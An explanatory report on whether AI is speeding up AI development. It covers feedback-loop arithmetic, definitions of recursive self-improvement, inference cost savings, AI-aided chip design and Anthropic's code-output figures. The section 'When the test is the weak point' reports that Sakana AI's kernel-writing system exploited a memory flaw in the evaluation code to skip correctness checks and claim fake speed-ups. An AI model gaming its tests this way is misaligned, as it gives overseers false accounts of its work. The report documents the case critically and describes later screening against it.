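# Feedback loops in AI development: what has been measured and what is projected

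## When is a speed-up a feedback loop?

A feedback loop in AI development is a cycle in which better AI speeds up the work of building still better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists more than two dozen later versions of this idea. For most of that time nobody could check it against a working example. AI systems now do a good part of the daily work at the companies that build them, so the idea can be tested at least partly by measurement.

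### From idea to finished model

Work on a new model begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a new source of data or a different way of rewarding good answers. Researchers write code to try each idea at small scale, run the experiments and read the results. Ideas that work go into a large training run, in which a program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well and solves practice problems. Engineers then make the finished model available to users, a stage called serving. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Experiments, training and serving all use compute, the computing power of specialised chips, and a company has to divide its limited supply among them.

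AI now contributes to nearly all of this, though very unevenly. Much of the help comes from agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a terminal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the agents' work in the company's research organisation into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 the agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August technical help and run monitoring had grown noticeably, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) similarly reports that Claude, the company's model, can carry out a well-specified experiment as well as skilled people or better, but falls well short of them in choosing goals. Companies also use AI to make serving models more efficient,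 which can free compute for research.

### Links and rounds

A speed-up is a feedback loop only if four things happen in turn. First, AI makes some task faster. Second, the organisation as a whole gets more research done as a result. Third, the extra research makes the next model better or brings it out sooner. Fourth, that model speeds up the original task more than its predecessor did.

Suppose an agent halves the time it takes to write the code for an experiment. If the experiments then have to wait for chips, the company does no more research than before. If the additional experiments test weak ideas, the next model is no better. And if the next model improves at law and conversation but not at experiment code, it won't speed up the research any further. In any of these cases, the speed-up is a one-off gain rather than a feedback loop. The gain may still be large and lasting. A company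 that works 20% faster from now on keeps that advantage, but it doesn't keep getting faster.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the same point in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input, and the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a loop has three links of 0.8 each, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of about 0.5%. If one of those links is only 0.1, the further improvement is about 0.06%. The loop needs only the skills that AI research uses, so progress on those skills could accelerate while ability in the wider economy did not. Cunningham and colleagues call this narrow acceleration.

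What comes back in one round becomes the starting point for the next. Say that the first round of AI help makes model development faster by G, and that every later round adds q times what the round before it added. Treating the gains as additive, the total for q below 1 approaches

$$G + qG + q^2G + \dots = \frac{G}{1-q}.$$

With G = 20% and q = 0.5, the rounds add 20 percentage points, then 10, then 5, then 2.5, and the total approaches 40%. This is a real feedback loop, and it eventually doubles the original gain. (If the gains multiply instead of adding, the limit is about 46%.) If a link is broken, q = 0 and the total stays at 20%. At q = 1 every round adds another 20 points, and above 1 every round adds more than the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

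The usual errors in measuring productivity make these cases hard to tell apart in the early rounds. After three rounds, the total is 54% for q = 0.9, 60% for q = 1 and 66% for q = 1.1. The total for q = 0.9 eventually levels off at 200%, while the other two never level off. The value of q can also change from one round to the next.

### Why the second gain is often smaller

A common reason for q to fall is a rule from computing, Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part took. If a share p of the job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

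$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times faster. Take a job of sixteen hours, half of it coding, and let AI make the coding eight times faster. The coding shrinks from eight hours to one, the job takes nine hours, and the whole is 1.78 times faster. Now let the next model double the speed of coding again. That saves half an hour out of nine, a speed-up of about 6% after one of 78%. Even instant coding could not bring the job below eight hours.

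As Anthropic's engineers produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects compute to be a further constraint.

Some bottlenecks lie in the technology itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process that depends on two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. Progress looks self-sustaining for a while, then stalls as the other algorithm comes to account for most of the resources used. They call this a growth spurt. A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If a kernel (a small program that carries out one of a model's mathematical operations on a chip) already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency, further improvements can at most double its efficiency.

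Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but a company can move people to the slow half, try to automate that half next, or do more of whatever has become easier. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done. So the law limits how much faster a given piece of work can go. The limit on a whole company is harder to calculate because it depends on how well the company reorganizes.

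### Five levels of evidence

Published figures on AI's contribution to AI research measure very different things, so it helps to group them by the part of the feedback loop they relate to.

| Level | What someone counts | Part of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), agent hours, spending on agents | Use of AI, before any effect |
| Output | Code merged, experiments run | Whether the organisation produces more |
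| Task speed | Time or quality on comparable tasks with and without AI | Whether AI makes the task faster |
| Pace of progress | Capability scores over time, or the compute needed to reach a fixed score | Whether models improve faster |
| Compounding | How much each model adds to the making of the next, over several rounds | Whether the gain returns, and how large it is when it does |

Activity is the easiest to count. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices. Companies seldom spend that much without some benefit, so the numbers are decent evidence that researchers find agents useful. They provide little evidence of results, because an agent that makes no progress also uses tokens.

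Measures of output come a step closer to showing a feedback loop. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the compute available for them had also grown a lot. Even a real rise in useful output may not speed up progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that maintaining the current pace now requires more automation.

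A controlled comparison comes closest to isolating what AI contributes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to people working with AI. The result depends heavily on which tasks the experimenters choose and how skilled the participants are, and tidy test problems leave out the vague goals and long horizons of real research. The comparison also can't show whether the task was what limited the company's progress. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates advanced models, warns that accurate experiments of this kind are very difficult to run, so people often rely on self-reports instead. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was about four times as much output with the company's newest model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

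AI progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. The best score on a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It came about ten months before Anthropic released the first preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, so agents of that kind are an unlikely cause. METR adds that the pace of progress is a lagging measure, because nobody can observe it until the new capabilities exist in a finished model. Estimating AI's contribution to that pace then requires separate estimates of what human research and training compute contributed.

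Testing for compounding requires making the same measurement on several successive models to find how much each one added to the productivity of the people and agents building the next. A single fast year isn't enough evidence, because extra chips or staff could have produced it. A finding at one level also doesn't by itself establish the same finding at another. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists lines of code, experiments and the company's own capabilities index under "outputs", although a company could double its code without changing the index.

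### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a common term in the public argument, but people mean quite different things by it. Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* try to clarify the term in a METR note. They write that everyone takes RSI to involve feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's piece, mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

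The same facts meet some of these definitions and not others. Agents already troubleshoot the infrastructure OpenAI uses to train its models, which is enough for the loosest definition. Anthropic is "not there yet" by its own definition. According to Cunningham's survey, Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound. OpenAI's September report measures the company's "progress toward RSI" but, as the programmer Willison (2026) noticed, never spells out the acronym.

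*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a different test. Each system in turn has to help build a successor that needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. A loop with q = 0.5 could pass this test for many rounds, even though the test seems close to requiring compounding. Each successor would be a little more efficient than the last, but the total would still approach a limit of 40%.

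This dispute conflates how much people still do with whether progress keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues show that answering one question does not settle the other, as Good assumed it would. Even under full automation, acceleration can die out if each discovery makes the next one harder or if the loop hits a bottleneck, and a loop with people in it could accelerate for some time. They therefore drop RSI as a technical term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to accelerate progress in capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. An advantage of this definition is that a claim of self-sustaining acceleration could, in principle, be shown to be false.

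### A reproduction number for AI research

The most explicit list of what to measure comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. The model behind it resembles the arithmetic of an epidemic, which spreads when each case causes more than one new case. It has four main quantities:

- the strength of the feedback, a: how much better AI would raise research productivity if nothing stood in the way;
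- the transfer to successor systems, χ: the fraction of that potential gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, integration and training;
- the rising difficulty, σ: how quickly further improvements get harder as capability advances;
- the cycle length, τ: the time before an improvement returns as faster research.

The first three make up the reproduction number, R = χa/σ. A small improvement grows from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. R plays roughly the same role as q, although it compares feedback with difficulty instead of one round's gain with the last. One of Burtsev's scenarios starts with a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, which gives R = 0.75. Raising χ to 0.8 without changing a or σ gives R = 1.2. On this account, a company could raise R above 1 by getting better at testing and absorbing what its AI systems produce, even if the systems themselves got no smarter.

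The ratio R does not include the cycle length τ, but τ limits the speed of growth. However much research a company does in each cycle, an improvement cannot grow faster than the rate ln(R)/τ. With R = 1.5 and a cycle of half a year, it can double about every ten months at best. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also emphasizes the duration of the loop, and argues that a super-exponential period would likely end once nobody can shorten the loop further.

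In the simplest version of the model, extra chips and staff speed up progress without changing R. Rapid progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop below the threshold can still matter a good deal. In Burtsev's baseline, artificial general intelligence arrives 24 years after 2026. Weak feedback, with R below 1 throughout, brings it forward by 2.7 years, and the strongest scenario brings it forward by 19.5 years. These figures show how the model behaves and are not forecasts, because Burtsev found no evidence that determines a, χ or σ separately and chose their values to span the range of outcomes.

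The framework also implies that studying one company at a time can miss a feedback loop. Researchers change jobs, read each other's papers and reuse each other's software, so an improvement at one laboratory can raise productivity at another. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7 and pass gains to each other at a strength of 0.4. Neither has a self-amplifying loop of its own, but their combined reproduction number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

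## Has AI made AI cheaper to run?

AI has very probably made AI cheaper to run, although nobody outside the companies can tell by how much. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had helped cut the cost of serving users by 20%, and Google has published smaller savings since 2025. Inference is a natural place to look for the first link of a feedback loop because engineers can time the old and new programs on the same chip, although even this comparison can go wrong, as the Japanese company Sakana AI found. It is much harder to find out whether cheaper inference helps develop the next model.

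### How a model produces an answer

A model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel in a few large matrix multiplications. For each token, every layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", which the model uses to calculate how that token affects later ones. The system stores these lists in the key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them.

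In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each run through the network (a forward pass) uses the latest token and the cache to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, extends the cache and starts the next pass. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, which must run one after another because each depends on the token before it.

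*Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the usual account that arithmetic limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data from its memory, limits decode. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. Every decode pass has to fetch all of it, which takes 20 milliseconds on a chip that can fetch 5,000 gigabytes a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes a small fraction of that time, and the arithmetic units are idle for the rest.

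Batching is the main remedy. If the chip handles 50 users in the same pass, it fetches the parameters once and uses them 50 times, so the cost per token falls steeply. This has a limit because each user's KV cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read that too. Larger batches also make each user wait longer.

Kernels are the programs that carry out the mathematics on the chip. The programmer who writes a kernel decides how to split a large multiplication into tiles that fit in the chip's small, fast memory, and in what order to move the data. Two kernels can compute the same result at very different speeds if one leaves the arithmetic units idle for lack of data.

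Load balancing assigns requests to chips. OpenAI first chooses a location by geography, free capacity and type of chip, then picks a copy of the model running there, and finally divides the work among the chips that hold that copy. It prefers a copy that already has the relevant cache. This matters a lot for agents, which resend the same instructions and history at every step. If that text is still cached, the system can skip most of the prefill.

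### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic units that sit idle during decode. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) used a small, fast draft model to generate the next few tokens and the large model to check them all in a single pass. Checking is much faster than generating because the tokens already exist, as in prefill, so the chip can process them in parallel.

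To check a token, the system compares the probability p that the large model gives it with the probability q that the draft model gave it. If p is at least as large as q, the system keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token, favouring those that the draft model had made too unlikely. Leviathan and colleagues prove that the resulting text follows exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone, so a bad draft model slows generation but doesn't lower quality.

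Let a be the chance that a drafted token is accepted and k the number of tokens drafted. Every pass produces at least one token. It produces a second if the first draft token passes (chance a), a third if the first two pass (chance a²), and so on. If all k pass, the large model adds one more of its own. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}.$$

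With k = 4, an acceptance rate of 0.7 gives 2.77 tokens per pass and a rate of 0.8 gives 3.36, which is 21% more. The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of being accepted, independently of its neighbours. Real text has easy and hard stretches, so the formula is an approximation.

Drafting also takes time. If the draft model takes a fraction c of the large model's time per run, the speed-up is the yield divided by 1 + kc. At c = 0.05, a yield of 2.77 gives a speed-up of 2.31. If engineers raise acceptance to 0.8 by using a bigger draft model that takes twice as long to run, the speed-up is 2.40, so a 21% gain in yield produces only a 4% gain in speed. Finding a draft model that is both accurate and fast means trying many designs. Agents are well suited to this work because the experiments are small and each produces a clear number.

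Cost savings are usually smaller than the yield suggests, because the large model wastes arithmetic on the tokens it rejects. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that, if drafting took no time or arithmetic, drafting five tokens at an acceptance rate of 0.8 would make generation 3.69 times as fast but still require 1.63 times as many arithmetic operations. A busy server with large batches may not have enough spare computing capacity for this. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, at the same acceptance rate and a fixed cost per token, speculative decoding raises throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and doubles it for the larger Llama 3.1 405B.

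### What OpenAI reported in July 2026

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) contains the most detailed claim that AI has made AI cheaper to run. OpenAI's engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, through its coding agent, Codex, to work on nearly every part of the process described above.

The first of two quantified results concerns the forward pass. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and it autonomously rewrote OpenAI's production kernels. OpenAI had trained the model to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two languages the company maintains for programming graphics chips. These efforts, "combined with broader kernel advancements from GPT‑5.6 Sol", cut end-to-end serving costs by 20%.

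The second result concerns speculative decoding. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the architecture of its own draft model, varying its size, structure and features. It also launched and monitored the draft model's training, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. Token-generation efficiency rose by more than 15%. OpenAI has published neither its acceptance rate nor the number of tokens it drafts, but with four drafted tokens (k = 4) and no change in drafting overhead, raising the acceptance rate from 0.70 to about 0.77 would produce a 15% gain.

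OpenAI gives no figures for the other improvements. The model helped analyse production traffic and test new ways of routing requests, and OpenAI says that better load balancing alone "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving. The model also searched for the best settings for each kind of workload. Engineers had previously relied on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to search.

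The 20% is an end-to-end figure, so it matters much more than a speed-up on a single kernel. OpenAI also pays these costs itself, so it has good reason to track them closely. I therefore expect that costs did fall by roughly that much, but it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to AI.

The biggest gap is that OpenAI does not say which version of the system the 20% saving is measured against. A new model family needs new kernels, and the first working version is rarely fast. If the comparison is with that first version, human engineers would also have found a good part of the saving, as they did for earlier models. For example, if they would have cut costs by 12% in the same time, costs would have fallen from 100 to 88 without AI and to 80 with it, so AI's own contribution would be a reduction of about 9%. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on only 25% of the tasks in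 inference and serving code, so engineers probably still did a good deal of the work.

The efficiency figures also don't include dates for the work behind them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, 33 days before the figures came out. Either the model did all of this work in about a month or, more likely, OpenAI had been using it internally for longer. A 20% saving would be remarkable in one month, but over a year it could be slower than the normal trend, since OpenAI itself describes the efficiency of GPT-5.6 as the result of years of improvements.

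A change in the mix of traffic could account for some of the gain in token generation. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured acceptance rates of 0.565 for chat and 0.518 for mathematics, using a one-billion-parameter draft model and a seven-billion-parameter main model. With k = 4, those rates give yields of 2.17 and 2.00, so a complete switch from mathematics to chat would raise the yield by 8% without any improvement to the draft model. Real shifts in traffic are smaller, but a careful comparison would still hold the mix constant, and OpenAI does not say whether it did.

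It's also unclear whether the two figures can be combined, because the 20% figure may already include some of the savings from the 15% rise in token-generation efficiency. That rise lowers the cost of generating a token by 13%, which would reduce total serving costs by about 8% if token generation makes up 60% of them.

### Small parts of large systems

Google had reported a similar result a year earlier, with a much smaller overall effect. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which the company's Gemini language models propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each version, and the models then propose changes to the best ones. The method needs a reliable score, and a kernel's running time seems to provide one.

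Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule for cutting a large matrix multiplication into tiles, in a kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. By Amdahl's law, if the kernel's running time fell by 23%, it took up 0.01/0.23, or about 4%, of training time. (If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the running time fell by 19% and the share was about 5%.) Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%.

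The same agent found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025, Google had used the rule for more than a year. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, as measured across the whole fleet after the change.

Google's 1% is for training and came from changing one kernel, while OpenAI's 20% is for serving and came from changing many, so the two figures don't show that AI became twenty times better at this work in fourteen months. The size of a gain also depends on how well optimized the code already was. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code had probably received less expert attention than Gemini's, and so had more room for improvement.

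### When the test is the weak point

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that wrote and improved kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim that the kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks. Outside users could not reproduce the speed-ups. Within days Sakana admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases the exploit let it avoid the check for correctness, so it could improve its score by skipping the calculation.

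Sakana's researchers then examined the problem in more detail in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their method on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for AI-written kernels. The average speed-up was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x once they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had reached fake speed-ups of 50x to 120x. In one kind of flawed task, the correct outputs are so small that rounding errors swamp them, so a program can pass without doing the calculation properly. Other kernels worked only for the particular input they were tested on.

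*EvoEngineer* (2025) independently tested the original system. The median kernel in Sakana's released collection ran at 0.82 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch. When the researchers fixed the flaw and re-ran the method, the median kernel ran at 1.10 times PyTorch's speed, a gain of about 10% rather than the advertised factor of ten or more.

Even a genuine speed-up over PyTorch may be of little use to a leading AI company, whose engineers have already replaced the slow parts of PyTorch with their own kernels. Lange and colleagues also found that backward passes, the calculations that adjust a model during training, improved less than forward passes, so a system that makes inference cheaper won't necessarily cut the cost of training as much.

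Researchers in at least some studies now routinely screen for this kind of cheating. Before comparing its results with Sakana's, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the fastest kernel for each of 59 problems, threw it out if it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, and moved on to the next. OpenAI has invested in tools that check kernels for numerical errors. OpenAI's cost figure is also harder to fake than a benchmark score because it covers the whole serving system. A faster kernel could still make a model's answers slightly worse, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of quality before and after the change.

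### From kernels to chips

AI has since been used to help design chips as well as the programs that run on them. AlphaEvolve's first contribution to chip design, in 2025, was to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip. Google's conventional design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so AlphaEvolve's change probably had no effect on the finished chip. By May 2026 Google DeepMind was regularly using AlphaEvolve to optimise the next generation of TPUs.

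OpenAI used its models to help design Jalapeño, its first inference chip. The most detailed figures are in 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's technical account. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025. It estimates that changes proposed by AI reduced the area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and its matrix unit by about 10%. One redesigned multiplier became about 15% smaller and took one clock cycle instead of two. Smaller circuits leave room for more computing power on the same piece of silicon.

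OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says AI helped the team take the chip from initial design to tape-out, when the design goes to the factory, in nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring and still call that extremely fast. Nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without AI. At peak, Jalapeño delivered 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with, but most of that advantage presumably comes from designing the chip only for inference. AI's contribution is clearer in the chip's software, where AI-written code for selected blocks of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts, though OpenAI notes that this does not apply to the full model.

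OpenAI has also applied its models to chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, and published the results in November 2026. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the gain in terms of power, performance and area (PPA). According to 凤凰网, however, the 14% is only the largest improvement on key blocks of the chip, and the gains on AMD's next flagship processor for general computing were below 10%. AMD's engineers had already optimised these blocks heavily, however, and AMD has put some of the changes into designs that it recently sent for manufacture. OpenAI says that the work achieved about a year's usual progress in under five months.

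The feedback loop is slower for chips than for kernels. OpenAI plans to start deploying the Jalapeño chip by the end of 2026, nearly two years after GPT-4o began suggesting changes to it. That makes the cycle length τ in Burtsev's model close to two years, whereas a new kernel can go into use within days or weeks of being written.

### Where the savings go

Cutting costs by 20% gives 25% more output per dollar (1/0.8 = 1.25). That speeds up research only if some of the gain is used for it. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, points out that faster code makes a model cheaper to run but no more capable, because the model's learned parameters stay the same.

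Suppose a company uses 60% of its compute for serving and 40% for research. If it cuts the compute needed for serving by 20%, the same traffic needs only 48% of the total. Moving the other 12 points to research increases research compute by 30%. If traffic grows by 10%, only about 7 points are left to move, and research compute rises by 18%. If traffic grows by 25%, nothing is left. The gain for research therefore depends on how much traffic grows, and no company has disclosed the figures needed to calculate it.

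OpenAI's public statements suggest that the savings will go mostly to users. In July OpenAI wrote that demand was growing faster than capacity, and promised to pass the improvements on to users and customers as cheaper and more widely available AI. In August it added that savings from its Jalapeño chip could support "continued investment in better models, products, and infrastructure", but didn't say how much would go to each. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip isn't designed for training new models. OpenAI could use it to serve models and free other chips for training, but it would have to choose to do so.

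Savings can help research even if the company doesn't move any chips from serving users to research. When demand grows by 25%, a company without the saving has to turn customers away, buy more chips or take them from research. A saving used entirely to serve users may therefore let research keep chips it would otherwise have lost. It may also bring in revenue that pays for more chips later.

Research also uses a lot of inference. Agents use it to write experiment code, and reinforcement learning uses it to generate many attempts at a problem so that the model can learn from the successful ones. If OpenAI also uses its new kernels for research, the same chips can do up to 25% more of this work without being reallocated. This seems the most plausible way for cheaper serving to speed up research, but OpenAI has not reported how much its research gained.

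Google's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is the clearest published case of a saving that went directly into making a new model, because Gemini itself helped to achieve it. By the formula for repeated rounds, a first gain of 1% leads to a total of 2% if each round adds half as much as the one before, and to 10% if each adds nine tenths as much. Google DeepMind's May 2026 account lists many new uses of AlphaEvolve but gives no second figure for Gemini's training time, so the size of the next gain is unknown.

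## Does more AI-written code mean more progress?

AI has taken over coding more fully than any other part of AI development. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than four fifths of the code, and the company merges eight times as much code per person as it did before 2025. Its researchers almost certainly get more done as a result, but far less than eight times as much. Plausible readings of the published numbers put the gain between 1.4 and 2.8 times. Studies of ordinary software developers also find that large increases in code lead to much smaller increases in finished software.

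### What Anthropic counts

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic added to its production code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the remaining lines include code that other programs generated.

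A share like this can't show how much faster the work goes. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If the engineer now writes 20 and Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% and output hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, the share is again 80%, but output is five times as high. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* also argues that nobody knows how to convert the share of AI-written code into a speed-up for engineers. The share also depends on whether one counts throwaway scripts and single commands.

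The eightfold figure is more informative because it measures output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as many lines per contributor per day as in 2021–2024, when the number stayed flat. Elsewhere in the same piece, Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 alone, which makes little difference, or as 2021–2025, which would make the rise somewhat steeper. Most of the growth is very recent, with output per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

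The eightfold rise that Anthropic attributes to the "typical engineer" is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few heavy users of agents could account for much of it. Line counts also measure quantity rather than quality, so Anthropic thinks the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the count.

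The two figures together suggest that Claude's true share is well above 80%. If output per person rose eightfold and Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times Anthropic's entire output per person before it had coding agents. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are unlikely to write more code by hand than they used to, so much of that 20% is probably Claude's work that the tracking missed, or automatically generated code.

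### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise would imply for researcher uplift. This is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output, as if that person worked that many times faster at everything. The calculation treats research output Y as a combination of code, C, and everything else a researcher produces, N, such as plans, interpretations and written results. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula called a Cobb-Douglas production function:

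$$Y = C^{\,b} N^{\,1-b}$$

Here b is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If the amount of code rises M-fold and N stays the same, the uplift is

$$U = M^{\,b}.$$

With b = 0.5 and M = 8, the uplift in research output is 8^0.5 = 2.83. The formula assumes diminishing returns, so each of the three doublings in an eightfold rise in code increases output by 41%.

The result depends a lot on b. Kwa uses 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people say is reasonable, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. If coding took only a third of researchers' time, the uplift would be exactly 2, and if it took a quarter, the uplift would be 1.68. The headline conclusion, that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, therefore holds only if coding took more than a third of their time.

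The result depends much less on whether code can replace other work. Economists measure how easily one good can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is low for complements, like left and right shoes, where more of one is nearly useless without more of the other, and high for substitutes, like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas assumes σ = 1. Kwa repeated the calculation for other values, each time working out how much faster coding must have become to produce the eightfold rise.

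| Elasticity σ | Speed-up in coding needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

An eightfold rise in code output implies almost the same uplift whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, extra code soon loses its value, so sensible researchers move their time to other work. Code output can then rise eightfold only if coding has become enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. If they are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding. The extra hours explain part of the eightfold rise, so coding has become only four or five times faster, but researchers make fuller use of that speed.

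Their close agreement is partly luck. σ has almost no effect on the uplift when M is close to e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is 8. For a smaller rise in code, the choice of σ matters more.

Amdahl's law gives a lower answer, 1.78 for the same half share and an eightfold speed-up, because it starts from coding speed and assumes a fixed job. In a fixed job every result needs the same amount of code, so code output also rises only 1.78-fold and could never more than double. Since an eightfold rise in code output is impossible under these assumptions, either Anthropic's researchers have changed how they work and now use far more code for each result, or many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones. The estimate of 2.83 assumes the first explanation, and most objections to it amount to the second.

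### How much of the new code counts?

AI tends to use more lines than people do for the same function. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten open-source developers completed tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines on the tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing Anthropic's 8-fold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in equivalent code and an uplift of 2.09. The ends of the interval give uplifts of 2.56 and 1.76. The evidence for this correction is weak, since it comes from ten people using models more than a year older than the ones behind Anthropic's figure.

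Kwa argues from the timing that verbosity can't explain most of the rise. AI already wrote the majority of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, so the later rise to 8 times probably doesn't come from wordy AI code replacing terse human code. Even if verbosity explained the entire rise to 2.5, the remaining 3.2-fold rise would give an uplift of 1.79. Kwa concedes that the code could keep getting longer once researchers have no time to read and trim it. On the other hand, many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026.

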